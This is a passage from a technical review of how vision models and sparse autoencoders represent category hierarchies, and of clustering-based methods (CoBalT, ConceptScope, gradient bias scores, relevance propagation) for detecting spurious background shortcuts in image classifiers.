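A ratio above 1 means that at least three quarters of the images in the group produce a stronger response than three quarters of the others. The neurons with high ratios often responded to shape, pose or background. Shape and pose distinguished birds, mammals and insects, while background features helped to distinguish fishes and geological formations. Fish classes may therefore form a cluster that matches WordNet partly because the pictures show water. Some pose detectors responded strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, so unrelated classes can also share features of the objects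 themselves.

### Human judgements at three levels

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, compared models with human judgments instead of a taxonomy. People saw three images and chose the odd one out. A model's choice is the image left over after pairing the two with the most similar activations. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model agrees with the majority of people, and guessing would score 33.3%.

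The dataset has questions at three levels of abstraction. Coarse questions compare broadly different categories, fine questions compare images within one category, and boundary questions test whether the model can identify where a category ends. The researchers tested several models before and after further training on human-like similarity judgements.

| Level | Original models | Agreement among people | After further training |
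|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 61.9% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 65.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4% to about 93% | 89.2% | up to 93.2% |

The original models were much better at recognising category boundaries than at relating broad categories to each other. ViT-B, a transformer trained to classify images, had the lowest coarse score at 36.1%, which is barely above guessing. Image classifiers like it scored at least 82% on the boundary questions.

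This is compatible with the finding that classification errors stay within natural objects or artefacts. An error depends mainly on which classes are nearest, and the classes nearest to a terrier are other dogs. A coarse judgement depends on whether dogs are closer to fish than to cars, and a network can get this wrong even when it places terriers near other dogs. A cluster that joins dog breeds is therefore more likely than one that joins dogs with fish, and the absence of an "animal" cluster is no reason to doubt the dog cluster.

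In ViT-B, the representations of lizard pictures were close to those of some plants and fruits, which Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute to similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Further training moved them closer to those of other animals. The researchers first adjusted one model to imitate human judgements, then used its judgements of ImageNet images to train the others. This change shows that these networks can represent a broad hierarchy, but not that ordinary training produces it.

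Agreement with people also does not show which features the model used. Given images of a seal, a fish and a car, a model that pairs the seal and the fish because both are pictured in water will pick the car as the odd one out, as people would.

### Hierarchy in the concept scores

The last two studies examined errors and activations, but the test clusters concept scores. An SAE can lose a hierarchy that is present in the activations when it converts them to scores. Suppose a terrier picture has the activation (1, 1), where the first number represents "dog" and the second "terrier". An SAE could describe it with two concepts that each score 1, for a total of 2, or learn a single direction halfway between them that scores 1.41. The sparsity penalty favours the second option. The "terrier" concept has then absorbed "dog", so the "dog" concept scores zero on terriers but still works for other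 dogs.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests an ordinary SAE with 20 concepts on artificial data with known parent and child features. The parent concepts did not become active when their children did. If the same happens with photographs, terriers and hounds may end up in separate clusters even though the vision model represents both as dogs. Clustering the original activations as well would help detect this.

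Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep general concepts, but the evidence that they recover a taxonomy is less direct than their name suggests. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained a version that reconstructs each activation several times, using progressively more of its strongest concepts. The first few concepts are meant to be coarse, and the later ones to add detail.

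To check for hierarchy, they rebuilt CLIP's activations from the Matryoshka SAE's strongest concepts and gradually added more. The reconstruction kept improving, while reconstructions from TopK SAEs levelled off soon after the 32 or 64 concepts used in their training. With all its active concepts, the Matryoshka SAE left at most 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.2% for a TopK SAE limited to 64.

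But this test, which does not involve a taxonomy, shows that a few concepts give a rough reconstruction and more give a better one, which is also true of principal components. For the concepts to form a hierarchy of categories, the strongest ones in a picture of a terrier would have to be general ones that also appear in pictures of hounds. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the Matryoshka scores preserved the neighbourhoods of CLIP's activations fairly well, with 0.81 to 0.85 on a measure of shared nearest neighbours. But a TopK SAE with 256 concepts reached 0.87, so the nested design had no clear advantage for clustering on this measure.

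*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures whether each concept responds to one kind of image. Let $s_{nm}$ be the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to DINOv2, and let $r_{nm}$ be the product of their scores for the concept, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. The monosemanticity score is the weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_{n\neq m} r_{nm}\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} r_{nm}}.$$

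The paper's printed formula divides by the number of image pairs instead, but this would give almost zero for any rare concept, and the reported scores go up to 1.00.

Matryoshka SAEs generally did better than BatchTopK SAEs. In layer 11 of CLIP, with as many concepts as the layer has neurons, the best concept scored 0.84 with a Matryoshka SAE and 0.61 with BatchTopK, while CLIP's best neuron scored 0.01. These figures describe only the best concept in each dictionary, and a larger dictionary will tend to have a higher best score. The scores do reflect human judgement. In a study with 1,000 questions, people's choice of the more consistent of two sets of images matched the scores in 79.0% of cases, and in 93.5% when the scores differed by more than 0.8.

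A high score is a poor guide to higher-level structure, though, because narrow concepts tend to score higher. One concept with a score of 0.9 responded to close-ups of koalas. A concept for "animal" would score much lower, even if it responded to all animals and nothing else, because animals can look very different from each other. A concept that responded only to grassy fields could also score well, since the similarity covers the whole image. A more direct test would find the lowest common ancestor of each concept's top images and check whether the supposedly general concepts have broader ancestors than the specific ones.

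### When backgrounds follow the taxonomy

Related classes are often found in the same setting. Fish live in water, cows and sheep graze in fields, and pans and kettles stand in kitchens. A model that represented only settings could therefore appear to have learned a taxonomy.

Suppose two pictures have a similarity of 0.60 when they share a setting and 0.20 when they do not, whatever objects they show. Suppose also that 80% of related pairs share a setting, compared with 10% of unrelated pairs. The average similarity is then

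$$0.8\times0.60+0.2\times0.20=0.52$$

for related pairs and

$$0.1\times0.60+0.9\times0.20=0.24$$

for unrelated ones. The similarities would match the taxonomy well although the model represents no objects at all.

In the ImageNet-9 results of Lowe and colleagues, described earlier, the clusters from a ResNet-50 trained with labels still matched the nine broad classes to some extent when only background texture was left. Backgrounds alone can therefore reproduce part of a taxonomy. But most of the match remained when the objects were placed on random backgrounds, which is good evidence for higher-level structure. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO depended more on the usual backgrounds.

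These experiments show that broad categories can persist when the background changes. But they used activations and only nine classes, so a particular cluster of concept scores still needs a separate check.

### Crossing kinship with setting

The most informative control compares related classes in different settings with unrelated classes in the same setting. The table shows the average similarity between the concept scores of two pictures for three imaginary models. One represents only settings, one represents only kinship (whether the classes are related), and one represents both.

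| Pair | Example | Setting only | Kinship only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related, same setting | Gull at sea, pelican at sea | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Related, different settings | Gull at sea, woodpecker in a forest | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated, same setting | Gull at sea, ship at sea | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Unrelated, different settings | Gull at sea, tractor in a field | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

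The first two models give identical results for gulls and pelicans, and for gulls and tractors. They differ only on the pairs in the two middle rows, and ordinary datasets may contain few such pairs.

With all four averages, the researcher can estimate the effect of kinship while holding the setting fixed. In the last column, related classes are more similar than unrelated ones by 0.15 in the same setting and by 0.25 in different settings, so the average effect of kinship is 0.20. Sharing a setting increases similarity by 0.25 for related classes and 0.35 for unrelated ones, an average of 0.30. This model represents both kinship and setting, but setting has the larger effect. If 80% of related pairs and 10% of unrelated pairs shared a setting, as before, simply comparing related with unrelated classes would give a difference of about 0.42, roughly twice the effect of kinship estimated with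 the setting held fixed.

Photographs for the middle rows can be hard to find, and unusual ones may differ in other ways. A gull in a car park may be closer to the camera than a gull at sea. Pasting each object onto every background at the same size solves this, as long as all four kinds of pair use pasted images and so have the same traces of editing. The Mixed-rand images of ImageNet-9 combine objects and backgrounds in this way, but the researcher also needs to know which class each background came from.

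The unrelated objects should look different from each other. Birds and aeroplanes both have wings, so a high similarity between them in the sky might come from the wings rather than the sky. A bird and a hot-air balloon would make a better pair. Larger objects also leave less background, which may change the balance between the effects of the object and the background. Repeating the comparison at two or three sizes would show whether the conclusion depends on object size.

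Twenty classes form 190 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each class appears in 19 of them. To test whether the effect of kinship could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the classes' positions in the taxonomy many times, keeping the images and their settings fixed, and recalculate the effect each time.

To examine a mixed cluster, the researcher can keep the existing cluster centres and assign each of the new images to the nearest one. If terriers and hounds pasted onto seascapes still fall in the dog cluster, and lawns without dogs do not, the cluster groups images by animal. If the empty lawns fall in it and the dogs on seascapes do not, the cluster groups images by setting, even if its classes are closely related in WordNet.

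## Clusters that join classes by their background

When a cluster joins classes that are far apart in a taxonomy, such as churches and parachutes, a shared background is a likely explanation, but unrelated objects can also have similar shapes. In *I Spy With My Little Eye*, Prasse, Bravo and colleagues (2024) found both cases in one small dataset. A picture of a plain church under a beautiful sky was grouped with most of the parachutes, and a parachute that looked like a roof ended up in the large church cluster.

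The study aimed to help social scientists sort large image collections by theme. Its method, minimum cost multicut, links every pair of images and gives each link a weight, which is positive for similar images and negative for dissimilar ones. With $s$ for the cosine similarity of two images, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $t$ for a threshold, the weight is

$$w=\log\frac{s}{1-s}+\log\frac{1-t}{t}.$$

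The algorithm looks for the clusters that minimise the total weight of the links between them, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters. The weight is zero when $s=t$, so a higher threshold leaves fewer positive links. (The paper describes the opposite effect, which contradicts its own formula.)

Prasse and colleagues applied the method to climate change pictures from Twitter. With activations from ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, one small cluster joined a hockey player with road construction workers, which the researchers attribute to the background and an object that the pictures shared. With DINOv2, the same pictures belonged to a cluster with almost 12,000 other images of people, a sensible broad category. Clustering the same images can therefore suggest a shortcut in one model and higher-level structure in another.

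On photographs of ten dog breeds, DINOv2's clusters also appeared to follow the dog's position and the background. Most images in each of these clusters came from a single breed, with a few outliers, so position and background mainly divided the breeds into smaller groups.

These interpretations all come from looking at examples. The study clustered activations of whole images rather than concept scores, so the result does not show what the hockey player and the road workers have in common. Separating objects from their surroundings before clustering makes the shared feature easier to identify.

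### Clustering regions instead of whole images

An algorithm that puts each image in one cluster has to group a gull on a lake with either other gulls or other lakes. Arefin and colleagues avoid this choice by clustering regions of each image. Their method, CoBalT ("concept balancing technique"), starts with a ResNet-50 that computes an activation $y_p$ for each patch $p$.

Slot attention then groups the patches. A slot is a learned vector $S_n$ that collects the patches most similar to it, and the slots compete for each patch:

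$$A_{np}=\frac{\exp(\cos(S_n,y_p)/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp(\cos(S_m,y_p)/\tau)},\qquad z_n=\sum_p A_{np}\,y_p.$$

Here $A_{np}$ is the share of patch $p$ assigned to slot $n$, and each patch's shares add up to 1. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharp the competition between slots is. With two slots and $\tau=0.1$, a patch whose cosine is 0.9 with the first slot and 0.6 with the second is assigned 95% to the first. The output $z_n$ describes everything assigned to slot $n$. On Waterbirds, the slots picked out bird parts and backgrounds such as trees and water.

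The next step, vector quantization, matches each slot's output to the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors $C_1,\dots,C_K$. With $\bar z_n$ for the output scaled to length one, slot $n$ gets the entry

$$k(n)=\arg\min_j \lVert C_j-\bar z_n\rVert^2.$$

Each entry represents a concept and is the centre of a cluster. CoBalT uses four slots, so an image can belong to up to four clusters. An image of a gull on a lake might belong to one cluster for white plumage and another for water.

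The system learns the slots and the codebook without class labels. Two copies of the network receive different crops of the same image and are trained to match the same region to the same codebook entry. Each entry also gradually moves towards the regions that match it.

Arefin and colleagues show sample images for two arbitrarily chosen entries. One entry seems to stand for trees or bamboo and the other for water, and both clusters mix landbirds with waterbirds. Waterbirds has background labels, but they do not measure how well the clusters match them. The samples alone do not show how many of the pictures with water are missing from the water cluster.

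A mix of classes is also less surprising in a cluster of regions than in a cluster of whole images, because a water cluster will include every class that appears near water, even if the data are balanced. The class proportions are more informative than the mix itself. As calculated earlier, a perfect water cluster in the Waterbirds training set would be 85% waterbirds, so water predicts the class there.

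### Changing how often each image appears

CoBalT uses the clusters to train a separate classifier. For each training image, it picks a cluster at random, then a class within that cluster, then an image of that class. If $|T_{c,y}|$ is the number of images of class $y$ in cluster $c$, the probability of picking the class is

$$p_{c,y}=\frac{|T_{c,y}|^{-\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}|T_{c,y'}|^{-\lambda}}.$$

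The aim is to balance the classes within each cluster, so that water no longer predicts "waterbird". Setting $\lambda=0$ would do this by making the classes equally likely. Any positive value favours the rarer class, and Arefin and colleagues set $\lambda=2$ for Waterbirds because its clusters were not well separated.

When the clusters are perfect, the formula heavily oversamples the smaller class in each one. A perfect water cluster holds 184 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds, but 97% of the images drawn from it would be landbirds. Almost every image drawn from a perfect land cluster would be a waterbird. With only these two clusters, about 98.5% of the images used to train the classifier would come from the two groups that make up 5% of the training set. The classifier could then learn the reverse shortcut and associate water with landbirds.

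The real clusters are imperfect, and some presumably represent parts of birds, so the actual effect must be weaker. The code might apply the probability to each image instead of each class. In that case $\lambda=1$ would balance the classes, but $\lambda=2$ would still draw 85% landbirds from a perfect water cluster.

### What the gain in accuracy shows about the clusters

Two earlier methods also use clusters to make a classifier more robust, but neither divides the image. GEORGE is the full name of the method whose clustering step appeared earlier, in which Sohoni and colleagues cluster a trained classifier's activations within each class. They then train a second classifier to minimise its average error on whichever cluster it does worst on:

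$$\min_f\ \max_c\ \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\text{loss}(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $n_c$ is the number of images in cluster $c$.

They argue for clustering a classifier's own activations because its predictions depend only on those activations. If waterbirds on land and on water had the same distribution of activations, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A large difference in accuracy therefore means the two groups are at least partly separable, although a clustering algorithm may still fail to separate them.

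The other method, SPARE, comes from *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023). Networks tend to learn simple features first, and these often include the spurious ones. SPARE therefore runs k-means on the classifier's outputs early in training, when images with and without the spurious feature should be easiest to separate. For CelebA, it clusters the activations just before the output instead, because that works better.

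Arefin and colleagues compare worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and a dataset of coloured digits. Each of the five classes in the digit dataset combines two digits, and 99.5% of the training images in a class share a colour. CoBalT appears twice in the table because the version of the classifier to keep from training can be chosen with or without group labels. Without them, the choice depends on average accuracy on the validation images.

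| Method | What it clusters | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 62.6% | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| GEORGE | activations of whole images | 76.2% | 54.9% | 76.4% |
| SPARE | outputs or activations early in training | 89.8% | 90.3% | 83.0% |
| CoBalT, with validation group labels | regions | 90.6% | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| CoBalT, without group labels | regions | 90.6% | 81.1% | 74.5% |

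On Waterbirds, CoBalT raises worst-group accuracy by 28 points over ordinary training but lowers average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.8%. It also does well without any group labels, which other methods can depend on heavily. JTT, which trains a second classifier with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong, reached 81.5% on CelebA with validation group labels and 40.6% without them.

The comparison lists GEORGE among the methods that use such labels, although Sohoni and colleagues choose their model by its accuracy on the clusters.

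CoBalT's 28-point gain in worst-group accuracy suggests that its clusters capture background, but only indirectly, because worst-group accuracy also depends on how training uses the clusters. On Waterbirds, sampling the four true groups equally often gave 86.3%, less than CoBalT achieved without knowing the groups. If worst-group accuracy measured only the quality of the clusters, no clustering could beat the true groups. SPARE came within a point of CoBalT without dividing images into regions.

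Informative clusters also do not guarantee high accuracy. In every training run of their own tests, Sohoni and colleagues found a cluster that contained most of the waterbirds on land, yet GEORGE is 14 points behind CoBalT in the table.

Some of CoBalT's gain could come from clustering even if the clusters were unrelated to background. If the clusters were random, each would have about the same class proportions as the whole training set. With $\lambda=2$, the sampling formula would then raise the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 4.6% of the images drawn, because waterbirds are the rarer class. It would also lower the share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 0.4%, so the net effect is hard to predict. Training with random clusters would show whether this happens, but Arefin and colleagues do not report that control. They also took the results for the other methods from earlier papers,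 so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

A test on CelebA suggests that the clusters do contribute to worst-group accuracy, which was 74.4% with a codebook of four entries and 86.7% to 88.3% with 8, 12 or 16. A codebook that is too small therefore seems to lose useful distinctions. On Waterbirds, using too many slots lowered worst-group accuracy, perhaps because it split up meaningful regions.

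Heat maps of the areas that influenced each prediction also show the ordinary classifier responding to backgrounds and the CoBalT classifier responding to birds. But these are selected examples, and they come from the final classifiers. A different network formed the clusters, so a water cluster does not show that the ordinary classifier relied on water.

### Little change on ImageNet-9

CoBalT's results are weaker on ImageNet-9, whose variants keep the object and replace the background. CoBalT hardly changed the background gap, which is the accuracy lost when backgrounds come from random classes instead of the same class.

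| Training | Mixed-same | Mixed-rand | Background gap | Only-FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 79.2% | 11.3 | 88.5% |
| CoBalT, chosen by average accuracy | 91.2% | 80.3% | 10.9 | 90.1% |
| CoBalT, chosen by inferred groups | 91.2% | 80.1% | 11.1 | 90.0% |
| MaskTune | 91.1% | 78.6% | 12.5 | 88.1% |
| INCGN | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 | not given |

The gap fell from 11.3 points to 10.9 at best. Arefin and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and a difference of 0.4 points could easily be noise. CoBalT did improve accuracy by about one point on Mixed-rand and 1.6 points on images without a background, but it also improved on Mixed-same, where the background still fits the class. Most of the benefit therefore seems to be better recognition in general. (The paper claims a lead of 1.1 points on Mixed-same over MaskTune, which retrains a classifier with the most influential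 parts of each image hidden. Its own table gives a lead of 0.1.)

A small gap is not always an improvement. INCGN, a method based on generated images, has a gap of only 3.3 points because it does much worse than CoBalT when the background is helpful. Its accuracy on Mixed-rand is no better than CoBalT's.

CoBalT may have changed so little because its codebook for ImageNet-9 had only eight entries to cover the objects and backgrounds of nine broad classes. Lawns, forests and beaches may well have shared an entry. If so, balancing the classes within that entry could not remove each background's separate correlation with particular classes. Arefin and colleagues do not test this explanation.

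### Cues that have no region of their own

CoBalT assumes that the spurious feature occupies a different part of the image from the object. This holds for water behind a bird, but the colour of a digit covers the same pixels as its shape. A slot that covers the digit therefore includes both colour and shape, and the codebook has to represent them with a single entry. Gender in CelebA is similar, because it affects the whole face.

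Arefin and colleagues suggest that this is why CoBalT helps less on these two datasets. The coloured digits fit the explanation, since SPARE does better on them whether or not CoBalT has group labels. CelebA fits less clearly. When they inferred validation groups from clusters and classes, the classifier with the best accuracy on the worst inferred group reached 89.2%, close to SPARE's 90.3%. The slots captured noses, eyes and hair, some of which may partly indicate gender.

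The method does better where the cue has a clear location. In a dataset of six actions, each associated with a type of place, accuracy rose from 51.9% with ordinary training to 67.0%. UrbanCars has two spurious attributes, the background and an extra object such as a cow or a fireplug. CoBalT's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was about three points higher than SPARE's, but results varied by about that much between runs.

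### Sorting concepts into target, context and bias

CoBalT's codebook entries have no names, so someone has to look at the images to tell that an entry represents water. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) automates both the naming and the judgement of whether a concept belongs to the class.

They divide the concepts of each class into three types. A target concept is essential for recognising the class, such as the shell of a sea turtle. A context concept occurs with the class but isn't needed to recognise it, such as an underwater scene. A bias concept is a context concept that is unusually prominent in the class. The beach is a bias concept for leatherback turtles, because about 75% of their pictures in ImageNet show a beach and only 15% are underwater.

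The concepts come from an SAE that Choi and Lim trained on CLIP's patch activations for ImageNet. They averaged each concept's score over an image's patches. They then discarded concepts that never activated strongly and those that were active almost everywhere, which left 3,103 of the original 32,768. GPT-4o named these for about seven dollars, but the sorting doesn't use the names.

To find the target concepts, the method hides parts of the image. Let $P(x)$ be the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for image $x$ and its vector for the class name. Let $x_{-c}$ be the image with the regions for concept $c$ hidden, and $x_c$ the image with everything else hidden. The necessity and sufficiency of the concept are the averages, over images of the class, of

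$$N=\frac{P(x)}{P(x_{-c})},\qquad S=\frac{P(x_c)}{P(x)},$$

and the alignment score is $A=(N+S)/2$.

One picture of a freight car had a similarity of 0.25 to the class name. The similarity fell to 0.20 with the train hidden and rose to 0.27 with only the train visible. The train's necessity is therefore 1.25, its sufficiency is 1.08, and its alignment score is about 1.17. Hiding the railway tracks made almost no difference, and showing only the tracks lowered the similarity. Across the freight car class, the method labels "freight train" as a target concept and "railroad tracks" as context. The cut-off between the two is the mean alignment score for the class, plus one standard deviation in some datasets.

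This sorting depends on CLIP, which may associate seabirds with the sea. If CLIP recognised albatrosses mainly by the ocean, the method could count the ocean as a target concept and miss the shortcut. To check, Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP's average similarity between the images and the word "albatross" was 0.281 with the ocean background and 0.252 with the forest, so CLIP did have this bias. But the alignment scores still separated the bird from its surroundings.

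| Background | "Seabird" | "Ocean" | "Forest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 1.05 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Forest | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

On average, target concepts score 1.01 and context concepts 0.87, so the method classifies all three correctly. But the test covers one class with a mild bias, and a stronger bias might mislead the method. Choi and Lim also found close agreement between versions of CLIP trained on different datasets, but those versions may share the same associations.

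The last step averages each context concept's score over the images of a class, and labels the concept as bias if its average is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all the context concepts of that class. The calculation uses only that class, so if grass were equally common in pictures of cows, horses and sheep, it could count as a bias concept for all three, although it would not help a classifier tell them apart. Discarding concepts that are active almost everywhere reduces this problem, but researchers should still compare the averages between classes before treating a concept as a possible shortcut.

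### How accurately the concepts match real attributes

Choi and Lim tested the concepts on six datasets with labelled attributes. For each attribute, they chose the concept that best matched it on labelled training images, then used that concept's score to predict the attribute on new images. For comparison, they had two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, write captions, and a language model judged whether each caption implied the attribute. The table gives the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the images with the attribute and raises few false alarms.

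| Attributes | ConceptScope | LLaVA-NeXT | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Waterbirds backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The concepts did best on average, but the comparison favours them because labelled images were used to select the best concept and set its threshold, while the captions were used without any such tuning. A caption may also describe a picture correctly but leave out the attribute in question. One caption mentioned tall green grass where the label was "bamboo".

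The result of 0.78 for clustering by background is encouraging. The Waterbirds test involved separating four types of scene (bamboo forest, other forest, ocean and lake), which is harder than telling land from water. The weaker results for textures and emotions suggest that CLIP's concepts could miss a shortcut based on a subtle texture.

A second test checked whether the method could find known biases. For each class, it took the bias concepts of the other classes and retrieved the ten test images with the highest scores. For waterbirds, for example, it would look for the forests associated with landbirds. The test measured the share of those ten images that had the expected attribute.

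ConceptScope scored 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, but so did two earlier methods. Waterbirds is easy because half the waterbirds in the test set have land backgrounds, so ten random images would score about 50%. NICO++ is harder. It has six classes and six settings, such as rocks, grass and dim lighting, so random images would score 17%. ConceptScope scored 73% to 74% on it, while ViG-Bias, the best earlier method, scored 60% to 67%. Unlike the earlier methods, ConceptScope did this without training a classifier and examining the classifier's mistakes.

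### Biases that nobody had labelled

ConceptScope found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class in ordinary datasets. In ImageNet, birds often appeared near water, reptiles in terrariums, insects on leaves and some dog breeds at dog shows. Necklaces were also associated with mannequins, and bridegrooms with East Asian settings. In the scene dataset SUN397, ice rinks were associated with New York City. In a dataset of food photographs, burgers appeared with french fries.

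These findings describe the pictures, and a classifier trained on those pictures may or may not use the terrarium to recognise a reptile. The division between target and context can also depend on the task. Fries are irrelevant to whether something is a burger, but they would be useful evidence for a model that recognised fast-food meals.

To look for effects on real classifiers, Choi and Lim divided each class's ImageNet test images into four sets, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than average. Across 34 classifiers, accuracy was consistently highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower still when only the bias was strong, and lowest when both were weak.

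The first comparison is consistent with reliance on the bias concept, since accuracy was lower without it even when the target was strong. But images without the usual setting may also differ in other ways, such as having an unusual camera angle or more clutter. The target concepts seem to have mattered more than the bias concepts, because results were better with a strong target and a weak bias than with a weak target and a strong bias. The results followed the same order on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings.

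### Starting from the model's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for biases in the classifier itself. Their method needs class labels but no background labels. For each class, it takes the images that the classifier assigns to that class, cuts them into patches and factorises the patches' activations into a small number of concepts. The concept directions and scores must both be non-negative. On Waterbirds, they used a ResNet-18 and ten concepts per class.

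The method then examines misclassified images and calculates how their activations would have to change to correct the mistake. For an image with activation $a$, correct label $y$ and prediction error $L$, it takes one step in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L(a,y),$$

where $d$ is the size of the step.

The idea is easiest to see with the class "waterbird". A waterbird in a forest that the classifier calls a landbird already has the features of a waterbird. If the step makes the classifier correct by adding "sea", the classifier probably treats the sea as evidence for waterbirds. Conversely, for a landbird on water that the classifier calls a waterbird, the step should remove "sea". The bias score of a concept is

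$$\text{bias score}=\tfrac12\,(E_{\text{FN}}+E_{\text{FP}}).$$

$E_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of missed waterbirds to which the step adds the concept, minus the share from which the step removes it. $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of birds wrongly identified as waterbirds from which the step removes the concept, minus the share to which the step adds it. A score near 1 means the step almost always adds the concept, for $E_{\text{FN}}$, or removes it, for $E_{\text{FP}}$.

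On Waterbirds, concepts with scores above 0.55 mostly showed background. Their average absolute correlation with the background labels was 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other pairs of concepts and labels. This difference is more informative than statistical significance, because 79% of the other pairs were also significantly correlated.

The most common bias concepts were dense vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. Vitry and colleagues also found autumn foliage in about half of the training runs and coastlines in about a fifth. The autumn foliage concept sometimes included a bird's wing that resembled leaves, and the coastline concept often mistakenly included the edge between a bird and the sea. All four concepts are variants of the known land and water backgrounds, so the method recovered the known shortcut without background labels and in more detail than those labels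 provide. It did not reveal an unknown shortcut on this dataset.

Even recovering the known shortcut depended on some prior knowledge. The researchers used outlines of the birds to choose the patch size and the number of concepts, and they picked the 0.55 threshold after comparing bias scores with the true backgrounds. CelebA is a better test of discovery because they reused the Waterbirds settings there.

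One concept found for people who are not blond was a dark background colour, which had a correlation of 0.32 with being a man. The dataset's usual spurious attribute is gender, so the dark background is closer to an unexpected cue. But most of the other concepts showed hair, lips or eyes. The method also flagged a concept of blond hair as a bias for "blond", although blond hair is legitimate evidence for the class. A high score can therefore identify a feature that matters to the prediction without showing that it is spurious.

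Vitry and colleagues also removed the high-scoring concepts from the activations and ran the rest of the classifier without retraining it. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. This links the improvement to the selected concepts more directly than CoBalT's results do, because the network is the same before and after. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the results with random concepts varied too much for a clear comparison.

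The coloured digits were again difficult. Removing the selected concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0% when the images used to find them had the same bias as the training set. Removing concepts at random lowered it to 11.1%. The selected concepts probably combined colour with digit shape, so removing them also removed evidence the classifier needed.

The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse. If nearly every waterbird in the available images is on water, a classifier that relies on water will make few errors, so there will be few images that could reveal the shortcut.

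## Clustering what the model used for its predictions

A classifier that relies on water still labels most waterbirds correctly, so searching only its mistakes misses most of the evidence of that reliance. Relevance scores measure how much each pixel or concept contributed to one prediction, right or wrong. Clustering images by these scores groups them by what the classifier used rather than by everything it encodes.

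### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the classifier's score for one class, such as "waterbird", and passes that score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, write the rule as

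$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the later layer, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, usually the activation of $i$ multiplied by the weight of the connection. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score. Plotting the pixel relevances as an image gives a heatmap of the regions that contributed most.

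Suppose three neurons feed directly into the "waterbird" score, and each stands for one concept.

| Concept | Activation | Weight | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Webbed feet | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The classifier's score is 7, and water contributes 4 of that. Sky has the highest activation but no relevance, because the classifier gives it no weight. Clustering by activation could therefore group birds photographed against the sky, while clustering by relevance would ignore the sky.

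A concept can still be relevant to a prediction without the classifier relying on it. If the "landbird" score for this image is 2, removing the water lowers the "waterbird" score to 3 and leaves the prediction unchanged, even though water supplied more than half of the original "waterbird" score.

The scores also depend on the propagation rule. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 5 and −4.9, the basic rule would give its two inputs relevances of 50 and −49. The LRP-ε variant reduces such large scores by adding a small number to the denominator. Adding 0.1 here would give relevances of 25 and −24.5. Another variant, LRP-γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions. Researchers often use different rules at different depths of the same network.

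A heatmap shows which parts of an image were relevant to a prediction, but not always which feature of those parts the model used. A heatmap of a coloured digit, for example, cannot show whether the classifier used its colour or its shape. Researchers can avoid this problem by tracing relevance back only as far as an intermediate layer. In a convolutional network, each channel of such a layer responds to one pattern anywhere in the image. Adding up each channel's relevance over all positions gives a list of relevance scores for the image, one per channel. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) passes the relevance back through selected channels only, which produces a separate heatmap for each concept.

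This treats each channel as one concept, even though a channel can mix several. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) accept this because using channels is simple and reproduces the activations exactly. Their framework also allows other concept directions, but these may reproduce the activations only approximately.

### Relevance compared with activation

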